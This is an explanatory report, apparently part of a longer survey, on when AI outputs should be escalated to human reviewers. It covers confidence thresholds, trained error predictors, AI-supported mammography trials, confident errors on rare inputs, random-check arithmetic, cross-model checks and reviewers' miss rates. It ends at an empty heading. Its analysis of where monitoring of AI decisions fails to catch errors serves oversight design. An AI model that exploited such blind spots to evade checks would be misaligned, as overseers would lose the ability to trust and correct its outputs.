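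Chance also played a part. The two agents were no longer equally accurate on the held-out half, where Sonnet 5 got 75.2% right and GPT-5.4 got 69.3%. Sonnet 5's reviews covered 50 of its 93 errors, compared with about 28 for a random selection of the same size. GPT-5.4's reviews covered 65 of its 115 errors, compared with about 45 for a random selection. Stated confidence clearly helped both agents, but each still accepted more than 40% of its errors without review.

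Some agents' scores were too coarse to be very useful. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values across all its audits, and no threshold met the target without sending everything to review. Across all the agents, the average stated confidence was 89% for both "yes" and "no" verdicts, but "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "no" verdicts only 66%.

The researchers also tested a fixed rule that sent every "cannot be determined" verdict to a clinician and applied the confidence threshold only to the rest. They expected this to waste reviews, since such a verdict can be correct, but it needed slightly less review on average than the threshold alone (48.9% against 53.0%) because those verdicts were right only about half the time. An operator could, and probably should, combine the fixed rule with the threshold.

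These results fall far short of supporting a claim about rare failures. A 76% target allows errors in 24% of cases, which is 480 times the insurer's failure rate. Even if all 264 audits that Sonnet 5 accepted had been right, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1% on the error rate among accepted audits. A kind of case that occurs once in 2,000 had only a 17% chance of appearing in the held-out half, and an error on it would have counted the same as any of the other 93 errors.

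### Moderating texts and videos

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a trained error predictor in content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. The model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The last answer means the moderation policy doesn't cover the case, so someone has to clarify the policy and someone has to judge the post.

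Their predictor estimates the probability that the model is right. It is a ridge regression, a weighted sum that keeps the weights small so that overlapping signals don't distort it. Its inputs are the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose an inconclusive answer. The researchers compared the predictor with three simple signals from the token probabilities: the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and how widely the probability was spread.

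The text test had about 900 decisions. The researchers fixed the number of wrong decisions at 150 so that they could compare models fairly. The table covers the five models whose published scores and review totals agree, and the numbers of errors caught were calculated from those figures. "Simple" is whichever of the three simple signals had the lowest cost for that model. The cost columns are explained below.

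| Model | Reviews, simple | Reviews, trained | Errors caught, simple | Errors caught, trained | Cost, simple | Cost, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 331 | 148 | 117 | 105 | 245 | 140 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 258 | 212 | 126 | 123 | 189 | 163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 315 | 227 | 117 | 111 | 235 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 248 | 162 | 120 | 108 | 189 | 146 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 297 | 238 | 124 | 119 | 216 | 183 |

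For every model here, the trained predictor sent fewer cases to people for review and caught slightly fewer errors. With GPT-4o mini, it cut reviews by more than half and missed 12 more errors.

Whether that saves money depends on the costs of reviews and errors. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' hourly pay and the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose. By their estimates, a review costs 64% as much as an error, and the trained predictor cut the expected cost for GPT-4o mini from $132 with the best simple signal to $38. Trusting GPT-4o mini every time would have cost $127. For the other text models, the predictor cut the expected cost by about 30% to 45%.

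Their formula flatters escalation, however. It charges for each error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, so catching an error counts twice. The cost columns in the table use a plainer sum, the errors that got through plus 0.64 for each review, all in units of one error. Trusting the model every time then costs 150. The trained predictor still beats the simple signals for all five models, but it beats doing nothing for only two of them, and for GPT-4o mini the saving is 7%. (The researchers had tuned their thresholds to their own formula, so a different threshold might do better on this sum.)

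Chow's rule predicts this, because at these prices a review saves money only if the output has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Of the cases the trained predictor escalated for GPT-4o mini, 71% were wrong, so the reviews saved slightly more than they cost. Of the cases the simple signal escalated, 35% were wrong. These calculations also assume that reviewers correct every wrong output they see. If they correct fewer than about 90%, even the 7% saving disappears.

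The simple signal caught 12 more of GPT-4o mini's errors than the trained predictor but required 183 extra reviews, or about 15 per additional error caught. At these settings, the simple signal is therefore the better choice for an operator whose errors each cost more than 15 reviews. Raising the trained predictor's threshold would be better still, because the predictor ranks cases more accurately. It ranked a right decision above a wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the simple signal.

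In a test on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the trained predictor had a lower expected cost, by the researchers' own formula, than the best simple signal for six of nine models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it sent 20 videos to people instead of 90, and the researchers report a cost reduction of 22%. But the test contained 45 errors, so at least 25 of them, more than half, must have got through, which the cost figures alone don't show.

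The models in this study are at least a generation old, and newer ones may give better signals. The predictor's training set of about 3,500 labelled text decisions also contained plenty of errors to learn from.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening differs from the other two fields because cancer is rare among the women screened. About six to eight of every 1,000 women who attend have a cancer that screening finds or that appears before the next round. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and AI could save much of that work by identifying the images that need less attention.

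Screening also has an independent record of what the readers missed in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others had not yet developed. Both kinds are found because the woman falls ill or seeks help, so the count doesn't depend on anyone re-reading the images.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI scored images from 1 to 10. Images that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one instead of two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

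*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the interim analysis of MASAI, covering 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, reports later results of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for the radiologists.

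Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women randomly assigned to the two groups. That is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a ratio of 0.88. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Among women without cancer, 98.5% in both groups had a correct negative result.

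The trial set out to show that AI was not much worse, with a 20% increase in interval cancers as the limit. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio had to lie below 1.20. For two groups of equal size with a and b interval cancers, the upper end is approximately

(a/b) × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 82 and 93, this is about 1.19. The published interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly. The result rules out an increase of more than 18% but does not establish whether there was a decrease.

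By this formula, such a trial needs many women. If each group had had 90 interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.34 and the trial would have failed, even though the groups did equally well. Lowering the upper end to 1.20 with equal counts takes about 231 interval cancers in each group. At a rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that requires about 131,000 women per group, well over twice the number in MASAI. The trial passed at its actual size because the AI group did better, whether through a real benefit or luck.

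MASAI is good evidence that, in this programme, one radiologist with AI can replace two for most images without a large increase in missed cancers. It can't show how much of this result is due to the score, because the radiologists also had the AI's marks on the images, which may have helped them find cancers that a single reader would otherwise have missed.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of the same AI system, covers the score alone. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which they had missed. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did not improve the second, which was 44.5%. The score is therefore best at picking out the cancers that radiologists find anyway. Under MASAI's rule, more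 than half of the images from women who later had an interval cancer would have gone to one reader instead of two.

### Breast screening in Germany

The German PRAIM study was larger, with 461,818 women at 12 sites, but it did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tagged the least suspicious images as "normal" and alerted a radiologist who had judged a highly suspicious image to be clear. It did neither for images in between. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, including those tagged normal.

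After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests was about the same. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the images tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. When the researchers discovered this, they had to replace their original analysis plan. Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without.

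The researchers had aimed for 200,000 women in each group, to show that AI lowered the detection rate by no more than 10%. At about six cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have about 1,200 cancers, and chance alone could shift the ratio of the two detection rates by about 8% either way. With 20,000 women per group, chance could shift it by about 25%, enough to hide a drop of more than 10%.

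The figures on images the AI tagged normal are the most useful for the insurer's problem. The AI group had 154,891 of these images. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a panel for discussion, called back 1,905 women, and found 20 cancers. People therefore caught a confident error by the AI in about 1 in 7,700 images tagged normal. Few other studies have measured confident errors this rare, and this one could do so only because people read every image.

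The true number of confident errors is at least 20, but how much higher is not yet known. A cancer missed by the AI and both radiologists would appear later as an interval cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have those results. The tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. In the control group, radiologists worked without the AI software, which classed 107,164 of their images as normal without showing them the result. Those images included 25 detected cancers, or 1 in 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have had about 36 instead of 20. This is weak evidence because the difference is only just larger than chance would explain and the groups were not randomly assigned. But radiologists also read tagged images faster, with a median of 16 seconds against 30 for images without a tag.

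The alerts instead caught human errors. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The outcome of the 1,156 alerts they rejected is still unknown. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have noticed some of them. PRAIM's higher detection rate therefore probably came much more from these alerts than from tagging easy images, and an insurer that only escalates low-confidence claims has no equivalent check on human decisions.

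The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But the programme would have missed the 20 cancers in those images, and nobody would have known about them until the women fell ill.

### An AI that decides alone when it is certain

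The nearest medical equivalent of the insurer's system is one in which the AI alone makes the decision for some patients. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues simulated this with 41,469 Dutch mammography examinations from 2003 to 2018, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the study.

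The AI gave each image a probability of cancer and a separate measure of certainty. When certainty was high, the AI's decision stood, whether to send the woman home or to call her back. When certainty was low, two radiologists read the image as usual. The separate measure was needed because, as Verboom says, the probability is often overconfident.

The AI was certain about 38% of the images. The simulated system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and called back almost the same share of women. The AI's certainty separated easier images from harder ones. The AI ranked a random image with cancer above a random healthy one 96% of the time when it was certain and 87% when it was not.

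Even so, the AI was not safe to leave alone on the images it classified with high confidence. It flagged 85.4% of the cancers in that group and missed about one in seven. Two radiologists did only slightly better, flagging 88.9% of the same cancers. The AI would have sent home a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist had also judged her image clear, and she was called back only because the second disagreed.

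The study can't show whether such a system would be safe in use. The full set contained only 34 interval cancers, about 17 in the test half, which is far too few to detect a moderate increase in missed cancers. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that a prospective trial would be ideal and that most women still want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

### How the measurements compare with the insurer's assumption

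The share of failures that the system escalates, e, can be calculated for the audits and the moderation test and compared with the insurer's assumed 60%.

| System | Failure rate without review | Share of cases escalated | Share of failures escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's assistant (assumed) | 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 60% |
| Audits, Sonnet 5 | 1 in 4 | 30% | 54% |
| Audits, GPT-5.4 | 1 in 3 | 39% | 57% |
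| Moderation, GPT-4o mini, trained predictor | 1 in 6 | 16% | 70% |
| Moderation, GPT-4o mini, simple signal | 1 in 6 | 37% | 78% |

The insurer's figure looks optimistic for a model's stated confidence, since both audit agents required three or four times as much review to reach a slightly lower figure. It looks more plausible for a good trained predictor. However, the failures in the last four rows are hundreds of times more common than heirs' claims, and a high e for common errors doesn't guarantee a high e for a rare one. If heirs' claims were one of 20 kinds of failure, and the assistant escalated every failure of the other 19 kinds, e would be about 95% overall but could still be zero for heirs' claims.

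The screening studies cover rare events, but they measure the combined performance of AI and radiologists. MASAI's interval cancers include both those that the AI scored low and those that a radiologist overlooked despite a high score, and the trial did not need to separate them. The Norwegian figures do separate them and are less encouraging, at 45% for the cancers that mattered most. PRAIM counted confident errors directly, but only those that a reader noticed.

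The insurer could test a new threshold by copying MASAI's design, assigning claims at random to the old or the new threshold and counting the wrong payments that escape each one. At the example's rate of about 25 escaped failures per 100,000 claims, reaching 231 in each group would take about 920,000 claims per group, or a year and a half of its entire business. The insurer would also need every wrong payment to come to light by itself, as an interval cancer does, but some never would, because an heir who doesn't know about the policy won't complain.

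## Confident errors and the random checks that find them

Reviewers see a confident error only if a random check picks it. Rare inputs may well produce a disproportionate share of these errors, because operators test confidence scores on labelled cases, and a few thousand labelled cases contain hardly any rare ones. If a score is badly wrong on heirs' claims, testing will probably not reveal it, and escalation will not either.

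### Why a score can be high on an unfamiliar input

A classifier computes a number for each possible answer and picks the highest. The usual formula for its confidence is

confidence = 1/(1 + Σ e^(−g))

where g is the winner's lead over another answer, and the sum runs over all the other answers. With two possible answers, a lead of 1 gives 73% confidence and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. The formula only compares the answers with one another. It has no term for how much the input resembles anything in the training data.

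Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network, a very common type, can be almost certain of its answer on inputs unlike any it was trained on. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula within each. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The score for each possible answer then changes at a constant rate. Unless two of the scores change at the same rate, the highest score's lead grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because it only divides the scores by a constant. A confidence threshold doesn't catch these inputs either, because the confidence eventually rises above any threshold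 below 100%.

Real pictures have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but the experiments showed a similar weakness. A network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of object averaged 95% confidence on its own test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds. A threshold that accepted 95% of the test pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

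An heir's claim is close to the training data in this sense, because it is an ordinary form with one unusual fact in it. The assistant may mistake it for the common case it most resembles. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) reports this pattern in a system that assigns diagnosis codes to medical records. When the system made errors on rare groups of codes, it often chose codes from frequent groups instead. An assistant that handles an heir's claim as an ordinary claim will probably also give it a similar confidence score.

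### Language models on rare cases

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that as facts become rarer, models' confidence doesn't fall in proportion to their accuracy. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured this on product recommendations. The share of recommended products that were in the shop's catalogue fell from 52% for users looking for popular items to 28% for users looking for obscure ones with a Mistral model, and from 50% to 40% with Claude. Average stated confidence hardly changed. Using conformal thresholds to filter out doubtful recommendations produced a median improvement of 0.02 percentage points, and in 18 of 48 settings the accepted recommendations contained a higher share of invented products than before filtering.

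In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Seven of eight small open models put the right disease first for 33–41% of patients with less rare diseases. None reached 5% on diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, and their stated confidence on those diseases was far too high. A conformal threshold failed to meet its guaranteed error rate on diseases absent from the labelled cases. Larger models did better but were also less accurate on the rare diseases, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro falling from 49.5% to 22.4%.

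Confident errors are also common in the strongest recent models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers was better and recorded the share of their errors made with at least 90% confidence. On an easier and a harder test, the shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 21% and 12% for Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. A 90% threshold would therefore escalate between about a third and nearly nine-tenths of failures, depending on the model and the test. The insurer's assumed 60% is near the middle of that range.

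Confidence was least useful on 200 general answers with no reference text to check them against. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human verdicts only 54–56% of the time, though their average confidence was between 91% and 96%.

Training can improve calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a model that learned to state its confidence on mathematics problems and was then better calibrated on science and trivia questions than most alternatives. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its method had an average calibration gap of 8 percentage points when the language changed, compared with 14 for token probabilities, but that the method's statistical guarantee doesn't hold after such a change. These results are averages over whole new subjects or languages, so they don't show how well calibrated a model is on one rare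 kind of case within a familiar subject.

### Two tests from autumn 2026

In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (September 2026), Nandakishore tested a complete escalation scheme, fixing its rules before seeing the results. Laya is a small open model with the same kind of output as Jev. He tested a version fine-tuned on four office tasks: reviewing the work of AI agents, customer service, invoices and security incidents. He used 1,000 decisions to calibrate the scores and to choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. He then applied that threshold to 1,000 new decisions.

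On the first set, the scheme accepted 64% of decisions and 9.2% of those were wrong. On the new set it accepted 67%, and 14.0% were wrong. Of the 177 security decisions it accepted, 26 were wrong. In one of them the model rated an incident's severity as 3 when the label was 4, with a calibrated confidence of 100%. (Another language model had supplied the labels, so "wrong" here means disagreement with that model. In this case its three answers had been unanimous.)

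Nandakishore traced the miss to the use of the same 1,000 decisions for both steps. The calibration method was flexible enough to fit the quirks of those decisions and push their known errors below the threshold, which made the accepted set look more accurate than it was. Temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, would have given 10.0% on the new set. A rule that kept the upper confidence bound below 10% would have given very nearly the same result, but would have accepted only 53% of decisions. He worked out both alternatives afterwards, so they are weaker evidence than the main result, but they agree with Li and colleagues, who found that with about 100 labelled cases, choosing a threshold by a confidence bound cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

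These repairs work only when the new cases resemble the old ones. When Nandakishore deleted the message thread from the customer-service cases, accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 11 percentage points. He also tested the model on 120 claims about unfamiliar documents. It was right 62% of the time, and no confidence threshold he tried brought the error rate among accepted answers down to 10%.

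*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) compared Jev with another version of Laya. The table shows the results when they accepted only decisions with at least 80% confidence.

| Task | Model | Right, all decisions | Accepted | Right, accepted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe posts on Bluesky | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
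| Rules of six Reddit communities | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| | Laya | 22.0% | 5.2% | 27.9% |

On the Bluesky posts, Jev's threshold sent 28% of decisions to people, and these included 69% of its errors. Laya's threshold sent 81% to people, and these included 79% of its errors, so picking the same number of posts at random would have caught slightly more. A different threshold would hardly help Laya, because its confidence ranked a right decision above a wrong one only 56% of the time. Jev's confidence could support some automation in moderation, where a platform can restore a wrongly removed post. But 5.7% of Jev's accepted decisions were still wrong, roughly 250 times the insurer's accepted error rate.

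### What people learn from escalated cases alone

If the insurer dropped its random checks, reviewers would still see 10,000 escalated claims a month and correct about 24 errors. Their record would look the same even if the number of confident errors rose from 20 a month to 200.

Recalibrating on the reviewed claims doesn't solve this. The heirs' claims that reviewers see are mostly those where the name on the form doesn't match the policy. If the insurer uses them to train an error predictor, the predictor will learn to escalate claims with mismatched names, which the assistant already does. It gets no examples of the heirs' claims with tidy forms, which get through without review.

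Weighting can correct for uneven sampling, as in importance sampling, but it can't make the escalated claims represent accepted claims that had no chance of being checked. Studying the scores more closely doesn't help either. Jiang and colleagues proved that it's impossible to tell from scores without labels which of two confidence measures works better. They constructed two situations with identical scores and the same overall accuracy. In one, the first measure accepted only right answers, while half of the answers the second accepted were wrong. In the other, the results were reversed.

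*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, reports its headline failure rate as a lower bound because the rate counts only failures confirmed by review. Unreviewed cases count as neither failures nor passes. The system also reviews an exploration sample, which, together with borderline cases, supplies the new kinds of failure that its screening learns from.

### The arithmetic of random checks

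Consider a different operator, with 100,000 accepted cases a month and a confident error in 1 of every 10,000. People check a random 5% of accepted cases, the low end of the range in Utah's pilot. The month's 10 confident errors are then spread among 100,000 cases, of which people see 5,000. The chance that they see at least one error is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

Over six months, people check 30,000 cases and the chance rises to 95%. By then about 60 confident errors have taken effect.

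The reviewer also has to recognise the error. With a catch rate of r, each check finds an error with probability r/10,000 instead of 1/10,000, so a lower catch rate has the same effect as fewer checks.

| Catch rate | Chance of finding an error in one month | In six months | Months until the chance is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 95% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 91% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 22% | 78% | 12 |
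| 20% | 10% | 45% | 30 |

If people check a random share a of accepted cases, and a check catches an error with probability r, the first confident error they find will on average be number 1/(a·r). With 5% checks and an 80% catch rate, that is the 25th. A rarer failure takes longer to find but on average does the same amount of damage first. An insurer might tolerate 25 misdirected payments, but a hospital could hardly tolerate 25 dangerous prescriptions. With the same catch rate, the hospital would have to check 25% of accepted cases to bring the average down to five. The rule applies to each cause separately, so with 5% checks, ten unrelated faults would each produce about 25 errors before discovery.

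How long it takes to find a failure depends on the number of checks, not the percentage of cases checked. An operator that checks 5% of its 1,000 accepted cases a month makes 50 checks a month, and would need 50 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure this rare. Even if people checked every case, reaching that chance would take two and a half years.

A month of 5,000 checks without an error is weak evidence that there are no confident errors. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 60 a month if reviewers catch every error, and up to 75 if they catch 80%. Measuring the error rate takes longer than finding out that it isn't zero. If reviewers who catch every error found three in six months, the true rate could still be between about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 3,400.

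### Checking unusual cases more often

Under uniform sampling, most checks go to cases that are almost certainly fine. Suppose the operator can pick out 2% of accepted cases as unusual, and these contain half of the confident errors. The operator could check all 2,000 of them and use the remaining 3,000 checks on the other 98,000. Perfect reviewers would then find about 5 errors a month instead of 0.5, with the same number of checks.

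Checking unusual cases more often means that errors in ordinary-looking cases take longer to find. The operator now checks 3% of the ordinary-looking cases instead of 5%, so it needs about 20 months instead of 12 to have a 95% chance of finding one of their errors. If it moved all its checks to the unusual cases, it would never find those errors and could no longer estimate its accepted error rate, so some uniform sampling has to remain.

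A first round of random checks can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of labels that an AI had given to LinkedIn job postings. Among the first 350 postings checked, people found 62 that the AI had wrongly left unflagged and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. After adjusting for uneven sampling, the missed postings accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the results, so the method directed the second round to unflagged postings. This worked because the errors were common. An operator who finds one error or none in the first round learns little about where the others are.

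### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An operator could use software to decide which cases count as unusual. Hein and colleagues retrained their picture classifier to give low confidence on random noise, and the share of house-number pictures with confidence above the threshold fell from 78% to 12%. The share stayed at 71% for pictures of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training pictures. The detector worked on obviously foreign inputs, but an heir's claim is more like the pictures of other objects.

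Other detectors read a model's internal activity and estimate whether its answer is wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested several on computer programs. For Qwen3-Coder, a simple detector ranked right answers above wrong ones 76% of the time on the programming language it had trained on. On other languages it fell to 67%, barely better than the model's own confidence at 64%, while a more elaborate version scored 73%. Results were better in *Legible Failures* (2026), which studied models that mix up which fact in a text belongs to whom. When the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of distraction changed, a detector still beat the model's own confidence without retraining on all six models, by about 10 percentage points on average. When two of these changed together, it beat the model's confidence on five of the six.

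These detectors seem worth using to direct extra checks if the operator has access to the model's internals. But they learn from known errors, so they are least reliable on faults nobody has seen.

### Asking a second model

Running the same model again is a poor way to detect confident errors. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) found no clear sign that overconfident errors were more sensitive to small changes than confident correct answers. Presenting the model's answer as someone else's may help a little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were up to 19.5% more confident in a solution to a school mathematics problem when it was presented as their own rather than the user's.

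A second model can flag wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty does. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, gave one model's answers to a second model and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. On exam questions, this measure ranked wrong answers above right ones 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The first model's uncertainty worked better on some trivia questions, and all the models tested were small.

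How much a second model adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is negligible for rare errors, so if both models fail equally often, the second model repeats a fraction of the first model's errors roughly equal to the correlation ρ and exposes the rest. The average correlation for written answers was about 0.25 in the tests, so a second model would expose about three-quarters of the errors. But that average comes from common errors. If both models have the same wrong rule about heirs, the second will expose none of the misdirected payments.

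Confident errors seem to be the ones that models share most. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three language models the grading decisions on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The models repeated Jev's verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. Part of this overlap may come from the human grades, because nearly all the models graded more strictly than people did. Li and colleagues also found that many apparent shared errors on one test were mistakes in the labels. Identifying a payee is less subjective than grading, so the insurer might see more disagreement between models, but it shouldn't count on three-quarters.

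Choosing a model from another company provides weak protection. When Gorbett and colleagues compared readings of models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because at those high error rates accuracy mattered as much as correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. The insurer could ask two models, in separate runs, whether the widow is the right payee and whether the son is, when only one of them can be. If both models say yes to both questions, they have certainly made the same error. The check misses the error if both models consistently name the wrong person, because their answers contain no contradiction. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the check exposed 30–78% of the false claims that both models accepted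 in their written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

### Complaints and later outcomes

People who suffer from an error sometimes report it. If 5% of confident errors lead to a complaint that staff recognise as justified, complaints find as many errors as a 5% random check with perfect reviewers, and nobody has to read the correct cases. If 20% do, the operator with 10 confident errors a month has about an 89% chance of hearing about at least one of that month's errors, though possibly much later. An operator may therefore gain more by making it easy to complain and sending complaints to the people who supervise the AI than by doubling its random checks.

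Complaints depend on someone noticing the error, which is often hard for the people who rely on an AI. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* points out that users often ask a model about obscure subjects because they can't check the answer themselves. Later outcomes can expose errors without a complaint, as interval cancers did in the screening trials. The insurer could compare old payments with court records of who inherited, but those records might arrive a year after the payment, and some estates never go to court. Complaints would also mainly reveal errors that cost claimants money. A claimant who received too much has little reason to write in, so the insurer would depend almost entirely on its own checks to find overpayments.

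## Whether the reviewer catches the error

The insurer's catch rate r is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers recognise and correct, and the 80% used so far is a guess. A reviewer who notices something odd about a claim but approves it anyway counts as having missed the error. According to the formula for escaped failures, the share that escapes is at least 1 − r, whichever cases the insurer picks for review. If reviewers miss 30% of the wrong outputs they review, 15 of the month's 50 misdirected payments get through even when people review all 100,000 claims.

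The formula also treats r as a constant, but experiments suggest that it depends on how often reviewers encounter errors and on what the AI has told them.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

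Radiologists show a similar pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the cancers that had been missed during normal screening. The comparison is imperfect because the later session was obviously an experiment, though people would probably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

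Part of the effect is sensible behaviour by reviewers. Suppose a claim has an oddity that is 20 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. If half of all outputs were wrong, the odds would be 20 to 1 that this claim is wrong. But only 30 of the insurer's 10,000 escalated claims are wrong, so an escalated claim with the oddity has about a 6% chance of being wrong. In a random check of accepted claims, the chance is below 0.5%. A reviewer who goes by what is most likely will approve the claim whether it was escalated or randomly checked.

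*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and also found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changes. It found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few studies tested prevalence below 1%.

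If this carries over to reviewing AI outputs, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. With Wolfe's miss rates and review of every case, errors would get past the reviewer in 1.6% of cases if the system fails on 10% of them, and in 0.3% if it fails on 1%. A tenfold drop in the system's failure rate would therefore reduce uncaught errors only about fivefold.

The frequency of each kind of target seems to matter too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Heirs' claims, at 0.05%, would be in the rarest group,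 and a reviewer who sees plenty of other errors might still overlook them.

There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in an insurance office. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some laboratory misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no". A reviewer with a claim form and a checklist also doesn't have to search a cluttered picture. But the checklist won't include "is the claimant an heir?" until someone has found the fault.

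### What the AI's answer does to the reviewer

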